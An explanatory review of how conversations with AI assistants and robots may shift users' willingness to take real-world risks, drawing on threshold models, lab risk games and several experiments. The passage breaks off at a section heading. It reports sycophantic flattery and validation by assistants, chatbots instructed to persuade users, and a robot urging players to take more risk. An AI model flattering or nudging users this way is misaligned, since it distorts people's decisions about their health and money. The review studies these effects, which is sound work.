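# Measuring how AI conversations shift users' willingness to take real-world risks

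## What does it mean for a conversation to change someone's willingness to take a risk?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are conversational systems that run on language models. People use them to draft text, look things up and talk through pending decisions about symptoms, savings, jobs and relationships. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reports that practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, was the most common kind of request adults made to the consumer version of ChatGPT in September 2026, at 28.1%.

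Suppose a woman has had a cough for five weeks. She thinks it is probably nothing and does not want to bother her doctor. An assistant tells her that doctors see coughs like hers every day and would rather she came in, and she books an appointment. Or suppose a man with $5,000 in savings has been watching a cryptocurrency token. An assistant compliments his research and remarks that he is young enough to earn the money back, and he buys. Neither has learned anything about coughs or tokens, but both have accepted a risk they were not going to take an hour earlier. She may waste a morning, and he may lose his savings.

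### Belief, confidence, preference, threshold, behaviour

Several things could have changed in these two people, and someone who sees only the booking and the purchase cannot tell which. The table lists each possible change separately, using the investor as the example.

| Term | Meaning | How it could move alone |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | How likely a person thinks an outcome is | He hears that a large exchange will list the token and raises his estimate that it will take off from 10% to 20%. He still wants better odds before he buys. |
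| Confidence | How sure a person says they are that a judgment or choice is right, whether or not it is | His estimate stays at 20%, but he stops calling it a guess. |
| Risk preference | How much uncertainty a person accepts for a possible gain when the odds are known | He would now take a coin-toss bet that he refused last week. |
| Action threshold | How likely a person must think an outcome is before they act on it | He decides that losing these particular savings would not hurt much, and will buy at worse odds. He still refuses the coin toss. |
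| Behaviour | What the person does | The assistant fills in the order form, and he confirms a purchase he had been putting off. |

Belief and confidence are easy to confuse. Two people can both put the chance of a serious illness at 4%, but one is more confident in that number because she has looked into it, while the other guessed when asked. Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right.

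Risk preference is the broadest of the five. Economists usually infer it from choices, such as those between lotteries with stated odds, while psychologists more often ask people how willing they are to take risks. *How people know their risk preference* calls these the revealed and stated preference traditions. An action threshold applies to a single decision, so it can fall while the person's risk preference stays the same.

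The rows overlap more in practice than on paper. A man who acquires a taste for long shots will probably want this token more, and an economist could say the completed order form lowers the cost of acting. Still, there is some evidence that one attitude can change without a related one changing as much. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings. The ratings moved toward both leniency and strictness, and the change was still there two weeks later. How severely the same people wanted to punish the wrongdoer changed less consistently. The experiment used questionnaire ratings, so it shows a difference between two judgments but doesn't measure behaviour.

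Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, classified 1.5 million Claude conversations by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some, users had apparently sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers could see only the conversations, so they could not confirm what happened afterwards. But if the remarks were sincere, these people acted without coming to hold the view their message expressed.

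### The threshold model

People can believe something to different degrees, but they must either act or not. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between degree of belief and the decision to act. In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out what the threshold should be for a doctor who is deciding whether to treat a patient and has no more tests to order. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their derivation, which takes only a few lines.

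Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has it, compared with leaving them untreated, and let C be the net cost of treating someone who does not. Treatment then brings B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so it is worth giving when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + B).

Medical papers usually write H, for harm, instead of C, and express the threshold in the equivalent form 1 / (1 + B/H). The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm, so if the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%.

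The same algebra applies to people who aren't doctors, such as the woman with the cough. Suppose she loses 1 unit, in time and embarrassment, from a needless visit and gains 19 from a visit that catches something serious. Her threshold is then 1/20, or 5%. She puts the chance of something serious at 4%, so her expected gain from a visit is 0.04 × 19 = 0.76. Her expected loss is 0.96 × 1 = 0.96, which is larger, so she stays home.

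Two different conversations would send her to the doctor. In the first, the belief route, the assistant asks about her smoking and explains why it matters, and her estimate rises to 6%. In the second, the threshold route, her estimate stays at 4%, but the assistant convinces her that nobody will think her foolish for coming in. If that makes a needless visit feel half as bad, her threshold drops to 0.5/19.5, or about 2.6%, which is below her estimate. An assistant that made catching an illness early feel twice as valuable would lower her threshold by the same amount, since 1/39 is also about 2.6%.

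Worry about making a needless visit deters some people from seeing a doctor. In *Public awareness of cancer in Britain*, a population survey, 36% of men and 41% of women named not wanting to waste the doctor's time as a barrier to seeking help. A 69-year-old man with a sore that would not heal told interviewers for *Worrying about wasting GP time as a barrier to help-seeking*, "I wouldn't want to waste a GP's time." People also start with different thresholds for seeking help. In *Promoting Help-Seeking in Response to Symptoms amongst Primary Care Patients*, patients at high risk of lung cancer who did not consult a doctor described a higher tolerance for symptoms than those who did.

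Values alone can change a threshold substantially. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues consider a patient who has had a blood clot and could keep taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents most further clots but sometimes causes major bleeding. Using a variant of the formula for preventing recurrences, they calculate that a patient who considers a bleed as bad as a clot should take the drug if the risk of another clot exceeds 5.9%. With the same trial data, the threshold is 0.3% for a patient who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot.

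Pauker and Kassirer meant their rule as advice, and people often act above or below the threshold it recommends, but it seems to predict the direction in which their choices shift. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, case descriptions with different ratios of benefit to harm. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio fell, although the agreement is less impressive because the instructions for the first case stated the recommended threshold. A version of the model that combines the calculation with the regret physicians expected to feel matched their choices better than the calculation alone. This matters for conversations with assistants because reassurance could plausibly change how much regret a person expects to feel without changing any medical fact.

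### When the estimate stays put and the checking stops

So far the woman has had to choose between going and staying home, but she could also find out more first. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added this option and replaced the single threshold with two. The doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, treat straight away above a "test-treatment" threshold, and between the two run the test and use the result to decide. For a person at home, the test might be calling a nurse or spending an evening reading about who owns the token.

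Such a check can be worth having even when the current estimate clearly favors one choice. Suppose a free call to a nurse would leave the woman's estimate at 10% one time in three and at 1% otherwise. The average is still 4%, so without the call she stays home. With the call, she goes to the doctor only if her estimate rises to 10%, when going makes sense, and gains on average ⅓ × (0.10 × 19 − 0.90 × 1), or about 0.33 units. If an assistant leaves her estimate at 4% but makes her feel certain of it, she misses that gain because she no longer sees a reason to call.

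This confidence route can also lead people to act. The investor's estimate may already be slightly above his threshold, and only a doubt makes him want to read more before buying. If the conversation removes that doubt, he buys tonight.

Psychologists have good reason to think that people's confidence in a decision affects whether they check it. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* treats confidence as an internal signal of how likely a decision is to be right, and cites several studies in which people who felt unsure looked for more information whether or not their first answer was correct. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, people asked to see the evidence again more often when they were less confident, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy.

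A small amount of information can cause this. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) asked 86 students to diagnose invented patients. One group studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and another never saw it. In the second of two experiments, the two groups were about equally accurate, but at the first step the group that had studied the sheet was overconfident by 28 percentage points, compared with 16 for the other group. Students who had studied the sheet asked for more symptoms 42% of the time, compared with 60% for those who never saw it. Students who kept the sheet throughout also asked 60% of the time, so the brief look reduced requests more than full access did. The diagnoses did not affect the students' own money or health.

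In *Thinking without knowing*, Stone, Parker and colleagues (2023) directly changed the confidence of people playing blackjack on a computer. They showed one group how overconfident its earlier answers about strategy had been, and gave the other a chart of odds that looked helpful but was hard to use. The groups' knowledge of the game did not diverge, but the chart group, which was more confident, bet an average of $67 a round, compared with $57, and used fewer of the available hints. Most of the difference in confidence came from the first group's drop from 78% to 72%, while the chart group's confidence barely rose. The differences in betting and hint use were statistically significant only on one-sided tests. The study is modest evidence that confidence alone changes how much people stake, and weaker evidence that raising confidence makes them bolder.

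### Why checking the facts is not enough

A developer who checks an assistant's answers for factual errors will catch much of what goes wrong on the belief route, such as an assistant confirming that a user with generic symptoms has a rare disease. This check works badly on the other two routes. The remark that doctors would rather the woman came in is probably true. The remark that the investor is young enough to earn his money back may also be true, and a compliment on his research is hardly a factual claim. A fact-checker could find no errors in either transcript and still miss the entire effect on the user's willingness to take a risk.

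An accurate answer can also raise confidence by leaving information out. In an exploratory result from *The illusion of information adequacy*, people given half the information about a decision rated their confidence in their recommendation at 0.71 on average, compared with 0.65 for people given all of it. To detect effects like these, a study has to measure the person as well as the transcript. It could, for instance, use signal detection methods, which separately measure how well people distinguish between cases and how readily they act.

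Researchers often use three terms for the sources of such shifts. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or supply arguments for the user's existing view. Anthropic found that sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism in conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs. Persuasion is an attempt to move someone toward a chosen position, whichever way they were leaning. The chatbot in the experiment by Teng and colleagues did this. Automation bias is people's tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, by following wrong advice or missing what the machine does not flag.

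### Shifts toward risk can help

Many people are too cautious, such as patients who stay home to spare their doctor's time. Stone and colleagues point out that even unjustified confidence may offset excessive risk aversion or get someone to start planning for retirement. Whether a shift does good depends on the true odds and on what the outcomes are worth to the person. A developer would have to establish both before calling the shift a fault.

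Suppose the token returns a profit of three times the stake if it takes off and loses the stake otherwise. With C = 1 and B = 3, the break-even chance is 25%. If the investor correctly puts the chance at 20%, he should keep his money, because he would lose an average of 20 cents per dollar staked. A conversation that halves how bad the loss feels would lower his threshold to about 14%, and he would make a bad bet. Another investor correctly puts the chance at 30%, can spare the money, and dreads the loss twice as much as it would actually hurt. His threshold is 40%, so he turns down a bet that would earn him an average of 20 cents per dollar. The same conversation would lower his threshold to 25%, and he would rightly take the bet.

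## How is risk-taking measured, and can a machine change it without giving any information?

Researchers measure risk-taking separately from beliefs about something like the investor's token by having people play short games with fixed odds. They then compare players who have interacted with a machine to players who have not.

### The games and how researchers score them

In the balloon task, a player presses the space bar to inflate a balloon on a screen. In the version Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues ran for *The Robot Made Me Do It*, each press added a penny to a temporary bank. The player could collect the money at any point and move on to the next of 30 balloons, but if the balloon burst first, she lost what was in the bank. The chance of a burst was 1/128 on the first press, 1/127 on the second, and so on.

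More presses indicate more risk-taking. Some researchers add up all the presses, while others average them over only the balloons that did not burst, because a burst ends the count before the player has chosen to stop. A player who plans to stop after k presses has a (128 − k)/128 chance of getting that far, so her expected earnings are k × (128 − k)/128 pence per balloon. These are highest at 64 presses, where they reach 32 pence. The standard instructions do not give the odds, so her score depends on what she believes about the balloons as well as on how much risk she accepts.

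The bomb task is simpler, as Bagnari de Seabra (2024) explains in *AI and Decision-Making Under Risk*, a master's thesis. A player sees 100 boxes, one of which hides a bomb, and decides how many to collect at 20 euro cents each. If one of her boxes contains the bomb, she gets nothing. Her score is the number of boxes she collects. Collecting 50 gives the highest average payout, so a player who takes fewer is risk averse and one who takes more is risk seeking. Economists can also use the score to estimate how much a person values additional money. If she values x euros at x to the power r, her best choice is 100 × r/(1 + r) boxes, so someone who takes 40 has an r of about 0.67. An r below 1 means that each extra euro matters less to her than the one before.

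In the Columbia Card Task, which de Groot and van Strien describe, the player turns over cards from an array of 32. The screen shows how many points a win card adds, how many a loss card subtracts and how many loss cards there are. In the "hot" version, she turns one card at a time until she stops or hits a loss card, and her score is the number of cards turned. The threshold formula applies to every card. If a win card adds 30 points and a loss card subtracts 250, the next card is worth turning only while the chance of a win is above 250/280, or about 89%. A player who cares only about her average points should therefore turn 23 cards if the array has one loss card and four if it has three. Because a loss card ends the round, it hides how many more cards she would have turned, so experimenters often rig the deck to put the loss cards last in most rounds.

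Economists often use a lottery instead of a game to measure a person's certainty equivalent, the sure amount she values as much as the lottery. They offer her, say, a 50% chance of $10 and otherwise nothing, next to a list of rising sure amounts. If she takes the lottery over $3 but prefers a sure $4, her certainty equivalent is between $3 and $4, although the lottery pays $5 on average. If her certainty equivalent rises after a conversation and the stated odds are the same, her risk preference has probably changed.

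Questionnaires are even cheaper, but the answers have no consequences for the person giving them. Hanoch and colleagues asked their students a single question, whether they were generally prepared to take risks or tried to avoid them. Other questionnaires list everyday risks, such as gambling, smoking or driving without a seat belt, and ask how often the person takes them.

### How well the scores agree

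People behave fairly consistently within one game. In Bagnari de Seabra's experiment, the numbers of cards participants chose in two rounds of a bomb task correlated at 0.67. Different measures of risk-taking agree much less. The same participants' choices were almost unrelated to their scores on a six-item risk-aversion questionnaire, with a correlation of −0.04. Among Hanoch and colleagues' students, balloon presses and self-rated risk-taking correlated at 0.06. *Tactile interaction with a robot leads to increased risk-taking* (Ren and Belpaeme, 2022) found a correlation of 0.44 between the same two measures, but in only 38 people.

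Evidence that laboratory measures predict real-world risk-taking is mixed. *CogBench* (2024), which gives psychological tasks to language models, quotes the balloon task's creators as finding scores "significantly correlated" with the real-world risks people said they took, though a significant correlation may still be small. Bagnari de Seabra cites later work in which laboratory measures predicted risky behavior in the field only weakly. De Groot (2025) devoted a doctoral thesis, *Challenges in the Measurement and Interpretation of Risk-Related Behaviour and Brain Activity*, to the difficulties.

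An imperfect measure of risk-taking can still detect a shift. If people randomly assigned to a machine press the space bar more than a control group does, something about the machine caused the difference. The weak correlations matter when researchers want to use those presses to predict real-world behavior, such as saving money or visiting a doctor.

### A robot that urged players on

Hanoch and colleagues randomly divided 180 psychology students, 154 of them women, into three equal groups. One group played the balloon task alone. Another played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 meters tall, which gave the instructions and then stayed silent. In the third group, Pepper also spoke when a student burst a balloon or stopped before 50 presses, with lines such as "Why did you stop pumping?"

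The median student in the encouraged group pressed 1.23 times as often as the median student playing alone and burst 1.38 times as many balloons. The silent robot made almost no difference. The reported p-value for presses is below 0.001, which is probably too low because the model used assumes people vary much less than they usually do in this game. An ordinary comparison of earnings gives p = 0.02.

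The encouraged students also earned 20% more on average, which makes sense because the best stopping point is 64 presses and the robot prodded people who had stopped before 50. But the encouragement may have given them information. A student who doesn't know the odds could reasonably take "Why did you stop pumping?" as a hint that the balloon will hold more air. In that case the robot changed her belief about the balloon and may not have changed her willingness to take risks.

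After a balloon burst, students playing alone pressed about a fifth less on the next one, while the encouraged students did not cut back. They were right not to in this game, because each balloon's bursting point is random, but an investor who ignores a loss in the same way could miss a real warning. The students with the silent robot did not clearly cut back after bursts either, yet they pressed no more overall than those playing alone, so the response to bursts can't fully explain why the encouraged students pressed more.

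Tony Belpaeme, who worked on the original experiment, later failed to replicate its main result. He and Ren had 38 people play the balloon task four times, in varying order, using a smaller robot called Nao. Players averaged 55 presses on unburst balloons with no robot and 56 when the robot encouraged them verbally, while a rise as large as the original would have been about 13 presses. There may have been less room for a rise because people playing without a robot were already going past 50 presses, the point at which Pepper had stopped prodding.

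In one of the other two conditions, the robot used the same words but also invited players to shake hands, give a high-five or touch its head, and the average rose to 62. In the other, it sat on their laps, and the average was 61. A high-five gives a player no information about when a balloon will burst, so this is the best evidence here that a machine can raise risk-taking without supplying facts. Calming people does not seem to be necessary, because stress measures fell with the brief touches but not with the robot on the lap.

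This is still one small experiment, and a chat assistant cannot touch people. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (Ren and Belpaeme, 2024) gives a longer account of what appears to be the same 38 people, so it is not independent confirmation. It also reports a study in which 36 other people touched a plastic box instead of a robot, which found no effect. However, the box could not speak, so the studies differed in more than what people touched.

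### An AI that did not exist

A machine might also make people bolder by making them feel more capable. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) fitted participants with a cap that records brain activity and told them an AI would read the signals and play inaudible tones to sharpen their thinking. The device never played any tones. Participants did a modified card task twice, once believing the device was on and once believing it was off. The cards lay face up for a second before being shuffled too fast to follow, and the device was supposed to help participants keep track of them.

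The 27 people in the analysis expected to score 480 points with the device and 347 without it, and most still believed in the device afterwards. But believing it was on had no clear direct effect on how many cards they turned. The model's coefficient is 0.42 cards, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 1.01. The model appears to code the two conditions as 1 and −1, so the difference between them is twice the coefficient, or about 0.8 cards a round, with a plausible range of about −0.4 to 2. For comparison, people turned about eight fewer cards when there were three loss cards instead of one.

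Villa and colleagues did find that the more points people expected to gain from the device, the more extra cards they turned when they thought it was on. This finding is weaker than the claim in the paper's subtitle that anticipating augmentation "increases risk-taking behavior", or the headline of Aalto University's press release, *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*. The experimenters controlled whether the device was supposedly on, but not how much each person expected from it, and optimistic people might respond differently for other reasons.

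An increase in the number of cards turned is also hard to interpret. Someone who thinks she can follow the shuffle thinks her next card is less likely to be a loss. She has received no true information, only a false belief about her own abilities. Turning more cards is a sensible response to that belief, so her action threshold may not have changed.

Larger studies support the first step, that a sham AI raises people's expectations. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in which participants who believed an AI was adapting word puzzles to them expected to do better, even after they had played. In a follow-up, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), participants still expected to do better when the system was described negatively. The evidence that these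 expectations affect risk-taking comes mainly from the 27 people with the cap.

### A chatbot to share the blame

Groups sometimes make riskier decisions than individuals do. One explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a decision each feel less accountable if it goes wrong. Bagnari de Seabra suggested that a chatbot could take the place of the other group members. In the threshold model, people would then blame themselves less for a loss, so they would act at worse odds.

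He tested this online with a bomb task of 64 cards, where 32 gives the highest average payout. Participants played two rounds, either alone or with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. A raffle decided who received their winnings of at most a few euros. Among the 138 people he analyzed, those playing alone went from an average of 26.2 cards in the first round to 23.4 in the second, while those with the chatbot stayed at about 28. The second-round gap of five cards was statistically significant (p = 0.038). It came mostly from people who had lost the first round, who became more cautious when playing alone but not when playing with the chatbot.

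Shared blame would produce this pattern, but the chatbot's instructions point to a simpler explanation. They described 32 cards as the most rational choice and included the odds for several other numbers for the chatbot to pass on. In the second round, 25% of the chatbot group chose exactly 32, compared with 5% of those playing alone. Since the people playing alone mostly chose fewer than 32 cards, advice to choose 32 would raise the average without changing how responsible anyone felt.

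Bagnari de Seabra used a four-item questionnaire on whether people think they control their own lives, rather than asking participants how responsible they felt. The questionnaire was too unreliable to settle much, and the most relevant result was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). He also acknowledges that the chatbot may have made people more confident in their choice, so that a loss did not shake them, but he did not measure confidence.

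The analysis also treats any choice above 52 cards as an outlier, even though a very risk-seeking player would make exactly such choices. The group sizes and percentages in the thesis imply that this rule removed six people who played alone and only one who had the chatbot. If the removed choices were similar in the two groups, putting them back would shrink the average gap over both rounds from about 3.4 cards to 1.9.

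We also can't infer much from these numbers about the size of the effect with present assistants. Pepper followed a script, the AI in the cap never spoke, and GPT-4o was instructed to recommend a particular answer. None of them discussed a decision from a participant's own life.

A cleaner test would give some people recommendations that a computer picked at random. Researchers have registered a trial with such a group, in which participants make 180 choices between options with stated payoffs and probabilities. Other groups get no recommendation, the most popular choice, or a prediction based on similar people or similar problems. Because participants can already see the odds, a recommendation can do little to change their beliefs about them. No results from the trial appear to be public.

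## How can a study tell a changed belief from a changed readiness to act?

Someone with a cough isn't told the odds that it is serious, whereas a participant in a laboratory lottery is told the odds of winning. A researcher who wants to know why the woman from the first section booked her appointment therefore has to find out what she believed before and after the conversation, and compare her with people who got only some of what the assistant gave her.

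### Comparison groups

Suppose researchers recruit people with a five-week cough, randomly divide them into five groups and count how many book an appointment within a week. The results here are invented.

| Group | Share who book |
|---|---|
| No chat | 20% |
| Chat about an unrelated subject, such as holiday plans | 22% |
| Page of text with the facts about coughs | 30% |
| Chat that gives the same facts in a neutral tone | 32% |
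| Chat that gives the same facts in a reassuring tone | 41% |

The 21-point gap between the first and last rows is the total effect of the reassuring assistant. A health service deciding whether to offer the assistant would care most about this number. But the no-chat group got no facts or reassurance, and may not have thought about their coughs that day, so any of these differences could explain the gap.

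The group that talked about holidays shows how much of the change comes from chatting with a machine at all, which is 2 points here. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of baseline in a series of persuasion experiments, with a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The control group also answers the same questions as everyone else, so any effect of the questions themselves occurs in every group. An unrelated chat does not control for time spent on the subject, though, because someone planning a holiday isn't thinking about her cough.

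The page of text separates the effect of the facts from the effect of the conversation. In the example, the facts alone account for 10 points, and getting them through a neutral chat adds only 2. Matching the facts is hard in practice because an assistant picks them to suit each user's questions. Researchers can partly solve this by giving each reader the facts from another participant's chat.

Tone accounts for the remaining 9 points. This comparison comes closest to isolating the threshold route, but researchers can easily change more than the tone by accident. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) used three versions of a chatbot, all running on Google's Gemini Flash with different instructions. One version was instructed to help people reflect on the problem and their own preferences without telling them the answer, so it differed from a chatbot that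 gives answers in what it told people as well as in its manner.

Tone can affect beliefs too. A cheerful assistant might lead the woman to infer that her cough is harmless, so researchers should also ask her how likely she thinks a serious illness is, how sure she is of that, and whether she would like a free call with a nurse first. If she still says 4%, is no surer than before and books anyway, her threshold has probably moved.

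### From saying to doing

Few studies observe what people later do in the real world. The outcomes that studies measure can be ranked by how close they are to real-world action. The furthest from it is a stated intention, which is what a participant says she would do with nothing at stake. Next is an incentivised choice, a decision that changes what the study pays her. The closest is behaviour that researchers observe later, such as an appointment or a card payment. VoxEU's *How inflation expectations affect households' spending decisions* describes a trial that measured this last kind of outcome. Economists combined a randomized experiment and a large survey with spending data from outside the survey, and found that households' inflation expectations affected what they spent.

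A conversation may change a user's beliefs without changing their readiness to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Conversations full of facts are good at changing opinions but were less effective at getting people to take political action.

Measures on the lower rungs are also more vulnerable to participants giving the answer they think the researchers want. If a participant says whether she would see a doctor, talks to an assistant that encourages her to go, and is then asked the same question again, she can easily guess which answer would please the researchers. She loses nothing by giving it. With real money at stake she could lose some by trying to please them, though not much if the stake is £1.

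Researchers can make a study's aim harder to guess. The economists Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Philipp Heil (2026) registered an experiment on AI advice under the bland title *Information Delivery Formats and Economic Decision-Making* and kept their analysis plan private until the study was complete. But outsiders cannot check published outcomes against the plan until it is released.

A long gap before the last question helps too. In the opinion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI shifted people's opinions by 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation and by 1.9 points when the researchers contacted them again, typically ten months later. The researchers argue that the effect would not last for months if people were only telling them what they wanted to hear. This is a good argument that the 1.9 points reflect a real change in opinion. Some of the other 11 points could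 still be politeness, although forgetting could also explain the drop.

### Acting more or judging better

If more people go to the doctor after talking to an assistant, it matters whether they are the right people. The signal detection measures mentioned in the first section can show whether they are. Let H be the share who act when they should and F the share who act when they need not. (This H is a hit rate and has nothing to do with the H for harm in medical papers.) The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Then

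sensitivity d' = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A sensitivity of zero means people act as often when they don't need to as when they should. A positive criterion means they lean toward holding back, and a negative one means they lean toward acting.

Suppose people read descriptions of patients and say which ones should see a doctor. Before getting any advice, they choose 60% of the patients who need a doctor (H) and 20% of those who don't (F). After the advice, they choose 80% and 40%.

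| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 60% | 20% | 0.25 + 0.84 ≈ 1.10 | −(0.25 − 0.84)/2 ≈ +0.29 |
| After advice | 80% | 40% | 0.84 + 0.25 ≈ 1.10 | −(0.84 − 0.25)/2 ≈ −0.29 |

People now act more readily but are no better at telling serious symptoms from minor ones. A researcher who looked only at patients who needed a doctor would see H rise from 60% to 80% and might conclude that the assistant had taught people to recognise serious symptoms. If it had, and the criterion had stayed at +0.29, F would have fallen. With a sensitivity of 1.68, for example, H would be 71% and F 13%.

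A lower criterion can still be good for people. In the first section, a visit that caught something serious counted as a gain of 19 units and a needless visit as a loss of 1. If 1,000 people with coughs respond to the advice as in the table, and 100 of them are seriously ill, another 20 ill people go to the doctor, a gain of 380 units, and another 180 healthy people go, a loss of 180. If only 20 of the 1,000 are ill, the gain is 76 and the loss is 196. The gain and loss are equal when 50 people, or 5%, are ill, which is also the threshold the formula gave for the woman with the cough.

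The criterion differs from the action threshold and can fall even when the threshold stays the same. If an assistant convinced everyone that coughs are twice as dangerous as they had thought, both ill and healthy people would go to the doctor more often, and the criterion would fall although nobody's threshold had changed. Researchers can tell a changed belief from a changed threshold by asking participants for a probability in every case. The probabilities rise if beliefs have changed, whereas people with a lower threshold go to the doctor at probabilities at which they would previously have stayed home.

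The measures also require researchers to know who should have acted. They can build a correct answer into written cases, but decisions about household spending, donations and shopping rarely have one, so studies of these decisions need other ways to tell a changed belief from a changed readiness to act.

### Inflation and the household budget

Pass-through is how much a change in belief changes what people do. In standard economic models, people adjust their spending a lot when their inflation expectations change, but in practice they adjust it much less. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, suspected that many households don't know what to do with a forecast. Someone who expects prices to rise could buy a car now, pay down the mortgage or move money out of a bank account, and may do nothing because there are so many options.

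In July 2026, researchers surveyed about 4,000 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group learned what inflation had actually been. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their own spending and saving. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then reported their expectations and spending plans, and divided an imaginary windfall among different assets.

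This crossed design allows the researchers to estimate pass-through separately for people who did and did not talk to the assistant. If E is a group's average expected inflation and S its average spending, then

pass-through without the chat = (S with information − S with neither) / (E with information − E with neither)

pass-through with the chat = (S with both − S with chat only) / (E with both − E with chat only)

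Because people receive the information at random, differences in personality or income should not explain the result. In an invented example, the information raises expected inflation from 3% to 4% whether or not people chat. Without the chat, that rise increases monthly spending from $3,000 to $3,020, a pass-through of $20 per percentage point. With the chat, the same rise cuts spending from $2,950 to $2,920, a pass-through of −$30 per point.

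In Gorodnichenko and Heil's experiment, respondents mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. The researchers found that this advice changed how people's expectations translated into planned and actual spending. The conversation left people's uncertainty about inflation, their explanations for it, and their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged.

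Of the three studies in this section, this one does the most to separate the routes. It varies beliefs about inflation independently of the conversation, so a changed forecast cannot fully explain a changed response to forecasts. Greater confidence about inflation looks like an unlikely explanation too. But a person who remains unsure about inflation can still come away certain that she should cancel a holiday.

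The remaining effect is a change in how people acted on a given expectation, which could have happened in two ways. The assistant may have lowered their threshold for cutting back by making it feel sensible or overdue. Or it may have given them a new belief, that cutting back is the right response to inflation. The second is closer to Gorodnichenko and Heil's interpretation, that households may know what will happen without knowing what to do about it. The design cannot separate the two explanations because people received the advice and the encouragement in the same conversation.

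The four groups also leave out two useful comparisons: people who spent five minutes thinking about their budget without an assistant, and people who read a page recommending that they cut back. Either activity might have had much the same effect. Since the experiment was an online survey, "actual spending" is probably what people later reported, which puts it a little below the top rung of the ladder.

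### Convincing advice and unchanged donations

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested whether advice that people find convincing changes what they do with money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how to split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the split for anyone who won. Before deciding, some participants discussed the split with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some discussed it with no one. After exclusions, the study had 572 people, about a quarter of whom acted as advisers.

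Participants rated the AI's advice as more convincing than the human advice by about 0.9 standard deviations, and the gaps for trustworthiness and rationality were about as large. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. It was also more agreeable, with 87% of the AI advisers affirming what the participant was doing, compared with 47% of the human ones.

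Yet donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The two kinds of adviser probably had similar effects partly because they recommended similar amounts. When advisers named a figure, it averaged £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. But when the researchers asked the model for its own decision outside a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times.

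The claim in the paper's title that neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour" is stronger than the data allow for the comparison with no advice. People who talked to the AI gave £4.60 less on average than people who got no advice, and the reported statistics imply a 95% interval from about £10 less to £1 more. A £10 drop would be a third of the average donation. Maier and colleagues also found the data 2.4 times as likely if the AI had no effect as if it had an effect of one of the sizes their standard method assumes, which they describe as weak evidence.

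The no-advice group also went straight to the final decision, while participants who were about to get advice first stated an amount they had in mind. Naming an amount may make people stick to it, so the comparison mixes the effect of advice with the effect of committing early. But skipping the question also made the comparison less precise. The first amount predicted the final one so well that adjusting for it improved precision as much as roughly tripling the number of participants, and the researchers could make that adjustment only when comparing the AI with human advisers. A future study could test whether the question itself matters by asking half of each group for a first amount.

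Only 64% of people with a human adviser believed that they were talking to a human, even though the researchers had told everyone that the study involved no deception. The donation result was the same among those who believed it.

Maier and colleagues' experiment comes closer to measuring real behaviour than a survey of intentions does, but it provides little evidence about the three routes. The researchers measured confidence in the decision, which averaged 82.7 with the AI and 78.7 with no advice. Neither that difference nor the one in donations was significant, and the two are about equally inconclusive. The researchers do not report asking how much good people thought a donation would do, so readers can't assess the belief route. Facts about malaria nets might have made people more generous while the AI's approval made them more comfortable keeping the money, and the two effects could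 have partly cancelled out. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. One person cut the planned donation by £96 after talking to the AI, and another raised it by £72 after talking to a human.

Despite this result, conversations with AI can change how much people donate. Maier and colleagues told their AI only to discuss the decision and stay on topic, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues told theirs to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The persuasive AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new donation decision about four and a half months later and no longer detected an effect.

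### Summaries that improve on the reviews

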